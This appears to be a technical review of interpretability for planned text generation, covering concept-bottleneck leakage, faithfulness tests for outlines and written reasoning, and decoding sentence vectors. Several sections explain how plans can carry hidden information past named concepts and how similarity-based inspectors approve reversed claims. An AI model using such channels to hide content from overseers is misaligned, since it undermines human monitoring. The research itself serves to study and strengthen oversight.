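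This matters for Steerling-8B because its discovered concepts and residual also let information bypass the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats any such bypass as a possible route for leakage. It also notes that forcing the second network to use only the named concepts can make its predictions much worse. Predictions also got much worse when Guide Labs removed the residual from its small models.

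### How much a plan can carry

A choice among $N$ options can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so it can leak at most that much. The table gives this limit for several kinds of plan. The two Steerling-8B figures are based only on which concepts are active at one position, not on how strong they are.

| Plan | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One of 32 labels | 5 bits |
| One of 32 labels, with a score from 100 possible values | 11.6 bits |
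| A score from 100 possible values for each of 32 labels | 213 bits |
| Steerling-8B: 32 of 33,732 known concepts | 364 bits |
| 64 codes from codebooks of 8,192 entries | 832 bits |
| Steerling-8B: 128 of 101,196 discovered concepts | 1,412 bits |
| Vector of real numbers | No fixed limit |

Choosing one token from Steerling-8B's vocabulary of 100,281 takes less than 17 bits, so the known concepts at a single position could in principle specify the next 21 tokens exactly. Real activations are much more constrained, but the limit on the number of active concepts is far too loose to keep out unlabelled information.

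A vector of real numbers has no limit because each number can have any precision. Noise imposes one. If a plan has $d$ numbers, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a maximum of

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits, where $S$ is the strength of the signal and $N$ that of the noise. Take STAR-LDM's plans of 768 numbers, with their added noise variance of 0.1. If the numbers have a variance of 1 to begin with, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1 and the limit is about 1,280 bits. The noise therefore restricts what a plan can hide, though 1,280 bits is still plenty for a sentence or two.

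Suppose a planner gives each paragraph of the flood report one of 32 labels and a score, and it labels the second paragraph "damage". The label loss pushes the score up but leaves some variation. During training, "damage" paragraphs with a mournful tone happen to score 0.93, and those that only list the lost houses score 0.91. The network that writes the text can use that difference to predict a word like "heartbreaking" a little better, so the text loss widens it. Eventually the score controls the tone. An observer who reads the label "damage" then knows the paragraph's topic but can't tell whether it will be mournful or just a list of losses.

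A plan with more capacity can also encode the wording. At 17 bits per token, 832 bits can encode about 49 tokens, so a set of codes that an observer has learned to read as "damage" could contain the full text of a long sentence. Even a single hard label can leak a little information, because when a paragraph would fit either "damage" or "cost", the planner's choice between them can encode tone.

### Proposed remedies

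In independent training, the writing network never receives the concept scores, so the text loss cannot change them. But this leaves the network unprepared for the planner's mistakes. Guide Labs compromised by giving the output layer the correct labels all the time at first, then half the time, and finally not at all. In small models, phasing out the correct labels entirely during the main training stage had no effect on capability. But when a judge rated how well the concepts' favored words matched their names, the score levelled off at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the company kept supplying the labels half the time. The finished Steerling-8B scored 3.77 even though it ended its training without correct labels, perhaps because its concepts had settled by then.

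Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences that carry tone, but it also removes information about how uncertain the model is. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, try to keep this information with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with different parts of the network randomly switched off. They report that this gives scores between 0 and 1 without leaking information.

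*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that training a representation to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other things. It proposes adding a penalty for any information beyond the concept itself. This addresses leakage most directly, but the quality of the labels limits how well it can work. With chunk-level labels, for example, the penalty would allow the "rescue" concept to activate at any token in a chunk with that label.

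Another approach is to represent the extra information elsewhere, in more named concepts or an unnamed channel. Guide Labs does both, and its labels include tones as well as topics, so there is less need to encode grief in "damage". However, its loss for separating known from discovered concepts detects only linear relationships, so it can miss dependence between uncorrelated signals, such as $x$ and $x^2$ when $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero.

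### Real explanations or the look of them

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts in unseen text with a score of 96.2%, meaning that a passage containing a concept gets a higher activation than one without it about 96% of the time. But the company trained the activations to match such labels, so a high score would be expected whether or not the model uses the concepts as their names suggest. A critic could say that training on labels has made the model look interpretable while other parts of it determine its output.

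The exact sum alone isn't enough to answer this objection. If someone replaced every concept activation with a random number, the residual would absorb the difference and the contributions would still add up to the right logit.

A better reply is that anyone can test the contributions by editing the concepts. In the "shelter" example, setting "disaster relief" to zero should lower the logit by exactly 3.6, from 7.2 to 3.6. The test works only if the program keeps the old residual, because recalculating it would add the missing concept back. If many such edits change the text as predicted, the concepts are part of the mechanism that produces it. A chatbot's written account of its own reasoning isn't guaranteed to reflect how it produced its answer.

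Such edits test the concept's effect, but not whether its name is accurate. Guide Labs makes this distinction with the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, even though the name leaves out gender.

Steering tests are weaker evidence because they add vectors to earlier layers, and the effect then passes through the rest of the network. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered ordinary language models toward four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered toward one task but steered toward an unrelated one when added together. A vector that makes Steerling-8B write about rescue at one strength may therefore have other effects at another. The company's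 last training stage also rewarded the model for responding to these vectors with typical words, so the model's steering scores partly measure that training.

A direct test for leakage would compare passages with the same correct label. If the strength of the "damage" concept predicts whether such passages are mournful or dry, it carries information about tone. If changing only that strength also changes the tone of the text, the model uses that information.

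## Does the text follow the plan?

Editing a concept in Steerling-8B shows whether that concept affects the next word. A plan for a paragraph or a whole report may likewise shape the text or merely resemble it. Someone can rely on the plan only if the text matches it, the plan shaped the text, and the plan leaves out nothing important.

### A match without a cause

A report can match its outline even if the outline had no effect on it. Suppose a user asks for the flood report and lists its five topics in order, and the model writes an outline with those five headings and then a report with five matching paragraphs. If someone swaps "rescue" and "cost" in the outline before the model starts writing the report, and the report still covers rescue before cost, the order came from the request.

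The report could also follow every point in its outline and still accuse a named contractor of blocking the culvert, an accusation that isn't in the outline. Any outline leaves out most of the text's content, so whether an omission matters depends on the reader. A lawyer would object to this one, though an editor checking the structure might not.

Matching is the share of plan items that appear in the text, and completeness is roughly the reverse, the share of the text's important claims that the plan covers. Causation requires a comparison. If $x$ is the request, $o$ the original outline and $o'$ a copy with one item added, the effect of that item is

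$$P(\text{item in text} \mid x, o') - P(\text{item in text} \mid x, o)$$

If a helicopter appears in 90 of 100 reports written from an outline that mentions one, and in 5 of 100 written from an outline that doesn't, the effect of the mention is 0.85. One report of each kind would be weak evidence, because models choose words partly at random.

### Four tests

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
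|---|---|---|
| Score each plan item against the text | How much of the plan appears in the text | Whether those items would have appeared anyway |
| Edit one item and look for the matching change | Whether that item affects the text | Whether other items do, or what the plan omits |
| Swap in another document's plan | Whether the plan can override the request | How the model treats a plan that suits the request |
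| Delete or shuffle the plan | Whether the output depends on the plan or its order | Whether the plan's meaning matters, or only its length and format |

The first test can also count claims in the text that the plan doesn't contain. This measures how completely the plan covers the text, which none of the other three tests does.

An edit needs a control, since a model may react to any change in wording. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes one for reasoning tasks. The researchers make one edit that changes a value, and with it the correct answer, and a placebo edit that preserves the meaning. For the flood outline, a real edit might change "boats" to "helicopters", and a placebo might change it to "small vessels".

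Swapping plans is a harsher test, and it can understate how closely a model follows its plans. If the flood report's outline is replaced with one for a report on a factory fire, a model may ignore it even if it follows ordinary outlines closely. Deleting the plan can instead overstate the plan's influence. A model trained with a plan may write badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar, and the experiments with planning tokens showed that even meaningless extra tokens can help.

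### Lists of names

In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a very simple textual plan called an entity chain, which lists the names, dates and numbers in a summary in order. They extracted these chains from human summaries and trained a 568-million-parameter model to write a chain and then a summary. For an article about a Disney film, the chain begins "Frozen | Disney" and continues with the characters in the second sentence.

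On CNN/Daily Mail, the planning model scored higher than the ordinary model on entity overlap with the human summary (53.2 versus 49.9 out of 100) and on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap (42.0 versus 41.0). On XSum, it scored 55.5 versus 53.5 on entity overlap and 39.8 versus 39.4 on ROUGE-L. However, the planning model had a million more pretraining steps. Without those extra steps, its entity score on XSum was still higher than the ordinary model's, at 54.6, but its ROUGE-L score was slightly lower, at 39.2.

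The chain strongly affects the text. When the researchers supplied the chain from the human summary, the entity score on XSum rose to 98.6. This was an easy form of the swap test because the chain suited the article. They also deleted chain entities that didn't appear in the article. On the XSum articles whose human summaries contain such entities, the share of the model's entities supported by the article rose from 36% to 75%. People's ratings of accuracy rose only from 3.31 to 3.53 out of 5.

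Their examples help explain the smaller gain. In a summary about a footballer called Leahy, the model planned the wrong first name, "Liam", and the number "two" for the length of the contract. Deleting both from the chain removed them from the summary, but the model then added that Leahy had joined "on a free transfer", which was in neither the chain nor the human summary. Another article quotes Lord Browne, a former head of BP. Given the chain "Brent Crude | Unions", the model attributed his remarks to "the former chief executive of the Unions". The summary included both names, but the chain couldn't show how they were related.

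### Questions and answers as a plan

Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, used plans that give more detail about each fact. Each plan, called a blueprint, is a list of question-and-answer pairs, such as "Who brought the families out? Volunteers." To create training examples, one program generated many questions from each human-written summary. Other programs discarded questions that produced a different answer from the original, kept at most one question per claim and removed overlapping questions.

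The researchers trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The first writes the whole blueprint and then the summary. The second writes only the answers before the summary and generates the questions separately, which keeps the output shorter. The third plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next.

The sentence-by-sentence version improved accuracy most consistently. The share of sentences supported by the source, as measured by a model, rose from 82.5% to 84.8% for answers compiled from web pages, from 56.1% to 64.4% for openings of Wikipedia articles and from 8.4% to 20.8% for recaps of television episodes. But its ROUGE scores fell by 1.4 to 5.0 points, and on the first two tasks people chose its summaries as the best less often than those of the model without plans.

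Annotators then checked each pair against the summary and rated how much the summary added to its blueprint, from 1 (nothing new) to 3 (a lot). The last row below compares human summaries with blueprints extracted from them.

| | Web answers: pairs missing | Pairs contradicted | TV recaps: pairs missing | Pairs contradicted | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole blueprint first | 6.3% | 4.1% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 1.76 |
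| Answers only first | 13.2% | 13.6% | 63.0% | 8.7% | 2.60 |
| One sentence at a time | 5.0% | 2.5% | 12.0% | 2.8% | 1.53 |
| Human summary | 3.6% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 1.39 |

The human row gives a rough margin of error, since a pair extracted from a summary should normally be in that summary. The first version had trouble with television recaps partly because it could write only 512 tokens, while the blueprint and recap together averaged 598 words in the training data.

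The version that followed its plan most closely on these two tasks also gives an observer the least advance notice of what it will write, because it produces each blueprint just before the one sentence it covers. Its pairs were also the most repetitive, and annotators called 82% of them redundant on television recaps.

Narayan and colleagues also edited blueprints. When they replaced a question about extinct dog breeds with one about what the Old English Bulldog was bred for, the second sentence of the answer changed to match. Removing question-answer pairs whose questions couldn't be answered from the source raised the share of supported sentences in television recaps from 20.8% to 24.1%. These edits show that the blueprint affects the text, though they mostly moved it closer to the source, which the model is meant to follow anyway. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) describes a web application that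 lets users edit blueprints.

### Plans with invented events

A summary can follow its plan closely and still be wrong if the plan is wrong. Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, tested this with Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on short stories and television episodes. They tried three kinds of plan: blueprints, lists of main events such as "Gravgak knocks Linden unconscious", and a combination of the two. For training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the event lists from human summaries.

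No kind of plan improved ROUGE scores by a full point over the same model trained without plans. Automatic measures of accuracy disagreed, so two of the researchers checked summaries of five stories by hand. In the "plan first" rows below, the model wrote a plan and then the summary. In the "separate" rows, it had learned to write both but wrote the summary without a plan to work from.

| Plan | Main events covered | Claims the story supports | Plan points in the summary |
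|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 75.3% | – |
| Blueprint first | 36.8% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Blueprint separate | 56.4% | 78.4% | 14.0% |
| Events first | 43.2% | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Events separate | 57.0% | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Both first | 37.7% | 71.3% | 97.8% |
| Both separate | 64.1% | 77.4% | 64.8% |
| Events first, from Claude | 74.2% | 84.6% | 87.8% |

In the "events separate" row, the plan couldn't have influenced the summary, yet 72% of the plan's points appeared in it because the same model had picked them from the same story. Many of the points behind the 92% in the row above might therefore have appeared without a plan. For blueprints, the separate plan matched only 14% of the time, presumably because two runs rarely choose the same small details. An adherence score means little without this kind of baseline, especially when the plan is vague.

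The plans contained invented content about as often as the summaries did, so following them closely didn't make the summaries more accurate. Writing the plan first also sometimes used up the space for the summary, which lowered coverage.

Grenander and colleagues then replaced the small model's event lists with Claude's. They checked a sample of Claude's points and found nearly all of them accurate. Coverage rose from 43% to 74% and accuracy from 74% to 85%, the best result in the table. Some of the gain probably came from no longer running out of space. The other 15% of claims were unsupported because the model tended to follow the plan and then make things up. This fits the earlier evidence from basketball summaries, where the wording contained errors even when the plans were taken from human texts. With only five stories, small differences between rows may be due to chance.

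### Tables in eight languages

*The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (Haussmann, 2025) tests blueprints on short descriptions of tables in English and seven other languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá. Haussmann generated two or three question-answer pairs for each English description, removed pairs with numbers that weren't in the table and machine-translated the rest. One set of models was trained to plan in English and write in the target language, and another to do both in the target language.

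The main measure was a model trained on human judgments of whether the table supports a description. On English alone, blueprints raised a small model's score from 0.513 to 0.523. Haussmann calls this significant, but the gain is only around 4% of the range of observed scores, which appears to run from about 0.49 to 0.72. Across all languages, the small model scored 0.552 without blueprints, 0.542 with translated ones and 0.525 with English ones. The order was the same for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Planning in English sometimes made the model mix two languages in one sentence.

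The descriptions also made limited use of their blueprints. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in letter sequences between English blueprint and description was 0.61 in the training data but only 0.39 in the model's output. One blueprint correctly gave 88% and the year 2003, but the description mentioned only the year. Poor translation added to the problem outside English, especially for Yorùbá. The English training set had 902 examples and no person rated the outputs, so the results are better evidence about small models with little data than about blueprints in general.

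### The parallel with written reasoning

Researchers have studied a similar question more thoroughly for models that write out their reasoning before an answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which an intermediate structure determines the final answer. For example, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, then adding up the points. The researchers flip an item and ask for the total again. A faithful model should give the total that matches the changed checklist.

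They tested 12 open models, with built-in reasoning switched off in the Qwen models. The table shows how often the answer agreed with the model's own structure and how often it agreed after an edit. In the code task, the structure lists the values that variables take as a program runs.

| | Grading: own structure | Edited | Fact-checking: own structure | Edited | Code: own structure | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
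| Qwen3 1.7B | 44% | 26% | 77% | 73% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 85% | 60% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 83% | 45% | 12% | 74% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 81% | 74% | 60% | 47% |

In the grading task, the total depends on the checklist, and the larger models' totals matched edited checklists as often as they had matched the models' own. In the code task, a capable model can work out the result from the program itself, and the largest model usually ignored the edited values. Agreement between plan and output before an edit poorly predicted agreement afterwards.

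Edits that introduced an error changed the answer more reliably than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for supervising a model by fixing its mistakes.

The gap nearly disappeared in most cases when the model had to pass the structure to an external program that calculated the answer, which left the model no other way to reach one. Instructions to trust the edited structure had mixed effects. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer answers that followed edits raised the share of grading cases in which its answer agreed with the structure both before and after the edit from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left that share at about 30%.

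Other methods differ in what they measure. *Project Ariadne* (2026) contradicts one step and reruns an agent from that point, so later steps can change too. *RFEval* (2026) requires both that the reasoning be consistent with the answer and that changing the reasoning have an effect. *LIFT* (2025) scores a step by how much less likely the original answer becomes after someone replaces the step and the model regenerates the reasoning that follows it:

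$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{P(\text{original answer, given the original reasoning})}{P(\text{original answer, given the changed reasoning})}$$

A score of 4.6 means the answer has become about 100 times less likely. Applying such a score to an outline could reveal an influence too weak to change the text in a single sample.

The parallel between reasoning steps and plans fails in some respects. A maths question normally has one correct answer, which a model can find without its written steps. A request for a flood report can be met by many good texts, so a plan is more useful to the model because it settles choices the request leaves open. Summaries fall in between, because the source fixes the facts but not which ones to include. Models should also respond differently to edits. A model solving a maths problem should often reject a false step, while a model writing a report should normally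 accept a change of order but perhaps not an invented death toll. An edited outline still allows more than one correct report, so someone has to judge whether the change in the text fits the edit.

Plans for software agents are a closer parallel, since they specify a sequence of actions. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by four models to fix bugs under eight variations of a plan. The standard plan improved results, and periodic reminders made the models depart from it less. A poor plan gave worse results than no plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) separates agents that abandon their plan from agents that carry out a plan unsuited to the task, two failures that need different fixes.

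### Outlines in long outputs

None of the seven writing measures in Song's comparison of outlining frameworks checks whether a text follows its outline. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the 2025 method of the same name, measures this directly. Its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, contains 784 tasks, most of which give the model an outline with requirements for individual sections. For example, a section might have to explain the origins of the ice hockey world championships, use the word "tournament" three times and be in German. A program or a language model checks each requirement only against the section it applies to.

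GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on tasks with outlines, Kimi K3 0.95 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.90. The much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 0.59. Even with long outlines and the most requirements, GPT-5.5 scored 0.91, while GPT-5 nano fell to 0.47. Adding requirements to other sections barely affected the strongest models' scores on a given section, but it steadily lowered GPT-5 nano's score.

When a text meets some of these requirements, that is also evidence that the instruction affected it. A section on ice hockey, for example, would hardly be in German by chance. But a section could meet a requirement about content just by saying what any article on the topic would say. The language model that checks the content requirements agrees only moderately with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73), and the score doesn't count claims that go beyond the requirements. The outlines come with the task, so the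 results don't show whether a model follows an outline it wrote itself.

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 299 tasks in which a model expands an outline extracted from a professional text. In separate experiments where models plan, draft and revise on their own, a strong planner and critic could help a weaker writer produce better results, but a strong writer couldn't make up for weak planning and criticism. The gain for weaker writers agrees with the improvement Phi-3.5-mini got from Claude's event lists.

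The best models had more trouble in LIFT-Bench when there was no outline and every requirement applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.71 and Kimi K3's to 0.84, although these tasks had far fewer requirements. So for the flood report, it may be easier to get a model to describe the boats in the third paragraph than to get it to keep the count of ruined houses consistent throughout.

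## Reading a vector plan and reading a written plan

To check a text against its plan, a reader first has to know what the plan contains. An English outline takes a few seconds to read. If the plan is a discrete code, someone has to look at the sentences that share the code and write a description of it. Reading a vector requires a tool, either a probe that tests for one property or a decoder that turns the vector into words.

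| Plan | What the observer does | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Written outline | Reads it | Reads too much into a vague heading |
| Discrete code | Looks up a description based on examples | Assumes the new sentence resembles the examples |
| Vector, with a probe | Tests for one property at a time | Misses properties that no probe covers |
| Vector, with a decoder | Reads a sentence made from the vector | Trusts a fluent sentence with a wrong detail |

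Written plans are the easiest to read, but their wording can mislead. Someone skimming an outline of the flood report might see "3. How the levee held up" and assume the levee held, though a section with that heading could just as well describe its collapse.

A decoder can also turn sequences of codes into written reasoning steps, as *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes. The paper's decoder recovers the mathematical logic but sometimes writes "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The researchers consider these errors trivial because they don't affect the reasoning. Such errors would matter more in a plan for a flood report, where a wrong name could hide who was about to be blamed.

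### What probes can find

Probes can recover a lot of information from sentence embeddings. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) found that linear probes could read most of the grammatical information in three encoders. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate how many separate claims a sentence makes. Given two sentences of equal length, the probe picked the one with more claims 67–71% of the time, about as often as human annotators agreed with one another.

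The equal lengths matter because a probe may otherwise just measure length. In *SPARTA* (2025), a single number in SONAR's embeddings had a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length.

It is also easier to use a vector to count a sentence's claims than to check for a particular one. Li and colleagues couldn't tell from the similarity between embeddings whether a sentence contained a given claim, but a classifier that read the words was right 92.8% of the time. An observer might therefore learn from a vector that the next sentence makes three claims, but not that one of them accuses the contractor.

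A successful probe doesn't show that the property it detects is important in the model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes could detect speech sounds in the upper layers of a speech model, although those sounds accounted for a negligible share of what the layers contained.

### Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence

In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2 to reason in sentence vectors, which a decoder can translate into whole sentences for an observer to read. They started with a pretrained model, whereas Meta trained its Large Concept Models from scratch.

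The researchers first trained GPT-2 as both encoder and decoder, using the hidden state at the last input token as the embedding. They compared two kinds:

- A semantic embedding comes from one reasoning step, and the decoder learns to rebuild that step.
- A contextual embedding comes from the question and the earlier steps, and the decoder learns to write the next step.

The decoder rebuilt at least 98.5% of unseen steps exactly from semantic embeddings. This test doesn't work for contextual embeddings, because several different next steps may be equally good.

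Another copy of GPT-2 then learned to predict the next vector from the question and the previous vectors. Its training used the SONAR-LLM loss, which scores each predicted vector based on the output a frozen decoder produces from it. An added term pulled the prediction toward the correct vector and away from the vectors of other steps.

The finished model can feed each predicted vector back into itself directly, or decode it into a sentence and re-encode that sentence. The table compares both methods with ordinary written reasoning on logic puzzles (ProsQA), commonsense questions, school maths problems (GSM8K) and a block-stacking task. "Aligned" embeddings are contextual embeddings trained further to resemble the semantic embedding of the same step.

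| Accuracy (%) | Logic | Commonsense | Maths | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Semantic, decoded at each step | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Contextual, decoded at each step | 91.4 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 70.0 |
| Aligned, decoded at each step | 79.8 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 76.3 |
| Semantic, vectors only | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
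| Contextual, vectors only | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Aligned, vectors only | 81.6 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 80.8 |

Contextual embeddings usually beat semantic ones, so a vector that is good for rebuilding a sentence isn't necessarily good for reasoning. With vectors alone, the contextual model clearly beat written reasoning on logic but fell behind on maths and blocks tasks, which require more precision. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its test score. They also used only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

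The aligned model used 30–62% less computation when it reasoned with vectors alone than written reasoning did. On the block-stacking task, decoding every step into text reduced the saving to 11%, so most of the saving there came from not generating the sentences an observer would want to read.

### Reading the hidden steps

SentenceLens, an inspection tool from Hwang and colleagues, sends the hidden state from any layer through the trained decoder. They asked GPT-2 Large why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options included "have fun" and "catching fish". The last two decoded steps before the answer described fishing as recreation, and the first of them added that people do it "for fun", but the model correctly chose "catching fish". The better reason, that catching fish provides food, appeared only in the middle layers. Someone who read only the finished steps would probably have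 predicted the wrong answer.

When GPT-4o rated the decoded steps, most scored above 3 out of 5 but below ordinary written reasoning. Their biggest weakness was logical soundness.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), a newer study of hidden reasoning, also had partial success with two models that reason in vectors. When the vectors were necessary for a correct answer, the researchers could recover the expected reasoning up to 65–93% of the time. Without knowing the expected reasoning in advance, they could find and verify a written version for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, where an observer most needs it. On logic tasks, the models almost always gave the same answers without the vectors, so even an accurate translation may describe reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

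A dedicated decoder reads a vector plan more accurately than matching each vector to its nearest word. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), such a decoder recovered every intermediate result in the right order for about half the questions, more than for any competing method. When the researchers changed a value in the question, the decoded reasoning usually changed to match, and the answer followed it far more often than with the other methods.

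### When "not" barely moves the vector

A decoder or probe can only recover distinctions that the vector preserves. Negation is a useful test because one short word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) added either "not" or, as noise, an article such as "the" to copies of each sentence. They measured each copy's cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A good encoder should give the negated copy a lower similarity than the noisy one.

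The table shows how much the similarity scores of the two kinds of copy overlapped, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical).

| Encoder | Short Dutch skill descriptions | English survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| GroNLP, trained on Dutch | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE, multilingual | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| FastText, Dutch version | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On the Dutch descriptions, FastText put the negated copies closer to the original than the noisy ones, the reverse of what it should do. MPNet hardly distinguished the two kinds of copy. Longer sentences were harder for most encoders, probably because one added word is a smaller part of a longer sentence. The program inserted words at random positions, so some copies were ungrammatical and some negations may not have reversed the meaning. Keuren and colleagues didn't test SONAR.

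*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* gives an example where SONAR places a sentence closer to its opposite than to a mild rewording. Changing "funding may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

A single example can exaggerate how badly encoders handle negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), eight of nine encoders put a headline about polar bear DNA closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. But across the sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer 77% of the time. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out that negation usually keeps most of a sentence's words, while a paraphrase replaces them. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the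 original, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase closer in roughly 79–90% of comparisons, though the test used only ten pairs of each kind per task.

A vector with low sensitivity to negation may still encode it. Cao improved negation detection by giving more weight to some of a vector's numbers, without retraining the encoder. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in the text encoders of image-search models, adding "not" moved different concepts in similar directions.

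### The levee held, or did not

Suppose the flood report's next planned sentence is about a levee. A simplified vector for that sentence might have three numbers, one each for the subject, whether the levee held, and the style of wording.

| Sentence | Vector | Similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The levee held. | (1, 0.1, 0) | 1.00 |
| The levee did not hold. | (1, −0.1, 0) | 0.98 |
| The flood bank stood firm. | (1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.93 |

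An inspector who approves any plan with a similarity above 0.95 to "The levee held" would approve the opposite claim and reject the accurate paraphrase. The inspector would miss that the report was about to describe a failed levee, which could change who gets blamed and whether readers think they are safe. A clustering program would probably give "The levee held" and its opposite the same code, so a codebook might not distinguish them either.

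A probe that checks the sign of the second number would separate them perfectly, but someone would have to think of training it. A decoder can also tell them apart if the vector is accurate. But if the vector should have encoded "held" and its second number was off by 0.15, the decoder might write "did not hold" just as fluently. If the second number was 0, the vector might not have favored either outcome, yet the decoded sentence would still state one. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and don't necessarily use a single one for negation, which makes the right direction harder to find.

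### Between and around real sentences

Predicted vectors often fall between the vectors of real sentences. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, the midpoint between "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" decoded to "I like to walk in the park," a sensible sentence that neither original supports. For two long sentences about a journey, one describing careful planning and the other chaos, a point near the middle decoded to a garbled account of obstacle arrangements that were "consequently timeless".

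The researchers also tested SONAR's known fragility by adding slight noise to the vector of a sentence with an estimate of $29 million and a range of $7.7 to $87 million. All ten decoded versions kept the $29 million but got the range wrong, and in one it became $7,700 to $8,700. The researchers don't show how the vector decodes without noise, so some of these errors may come from the decoder.

Errors can also build up when a model takes its own predictions as input. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, trained a network to predict the vector of the next state in puzzles such as block-stacking. When they replaced each prediction with the nearest real state before continuing, the network kept 92–99% of the accuracy it had when given the true state at every step. On a ferry puzzle, using the raw predictions reduced step accuracy from 94%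 to 68%. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that decoding and re-encoding each step made their model more resistant to noise, so turning vectors into sentences can make a system more stable as well as more readable.

### Recovering text from embeddings

STAR-LDM's sentence vectors come from an encoder without a matching decoder, but an outsider can sometimes train one. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reports that researchers recovered 50–70% of a sentence's words in 2020 and could recover 92% of 32-token texts exactly by 2023.

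*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the 2023 method to newer commercial encoders. One network makes a first guess at the text from its vector. A second compares the guess's embedding with the target vector and rewrites the guess up to five times. Training requires only texts and their embeddings, not access to the encoder's internals.

For one OpenAI encoder, the method exactly recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization and some spacing. Most reconstructions were close to the original overall, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't separately measure whether they preserved names and numbers.

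Some encoders suit this better than others. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) compared three encoders for turning brain recordings into text. SONAR's decoder reproduced sentences best, scoring 0.981 out of 1, and scored 0.902 for tolerance to noise. A T5-based encoder scored 0.813 for reproducing sentences and 0.333 for tolerance to noise.

These tests mostly start from embeddings of real sentences, but a plan may not match any sentence. As with SONAR, anyone inspecting a plan also needs the system's own decoder. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes how to search for a vector that makes an unchanged language model write a chosen text word for word. A different decoder might turn the same vector into nonsense.

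### The case for vectors and the case for words

A vector can represent several possibilities at once. Hwang and colleagues use this to explain why aligning contextual vectors with single sentences lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 92.6% to 81.6%, since tracking several possibilities helps solve those puzzles. This also makes a vector harder to inspect, because a decoder usually shows only one of the possibilities it represents.

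Vectors can also be largely independent of language. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* used SONAR to compare books with a large English collection. At the chosen threshold, it classified eight of ten translated books as familiar because the collection included their English originals. It classified nine of ten newly added books as new.

The third advantage of vector plans is that they are shorter. If $R$ reasoning steps have $L$ tokens each, the computation for attention grows with $L^2R^2$ for written reasoning but only $R^2$ for vectors. With ten steps of ten tokens, that is 10,000 units compared with 100. Decoding and re-encoding every step takes about $L^2R + R^2$, or 1,100 units. The measured savings were much smaller because the models also had to process the question and do other work.

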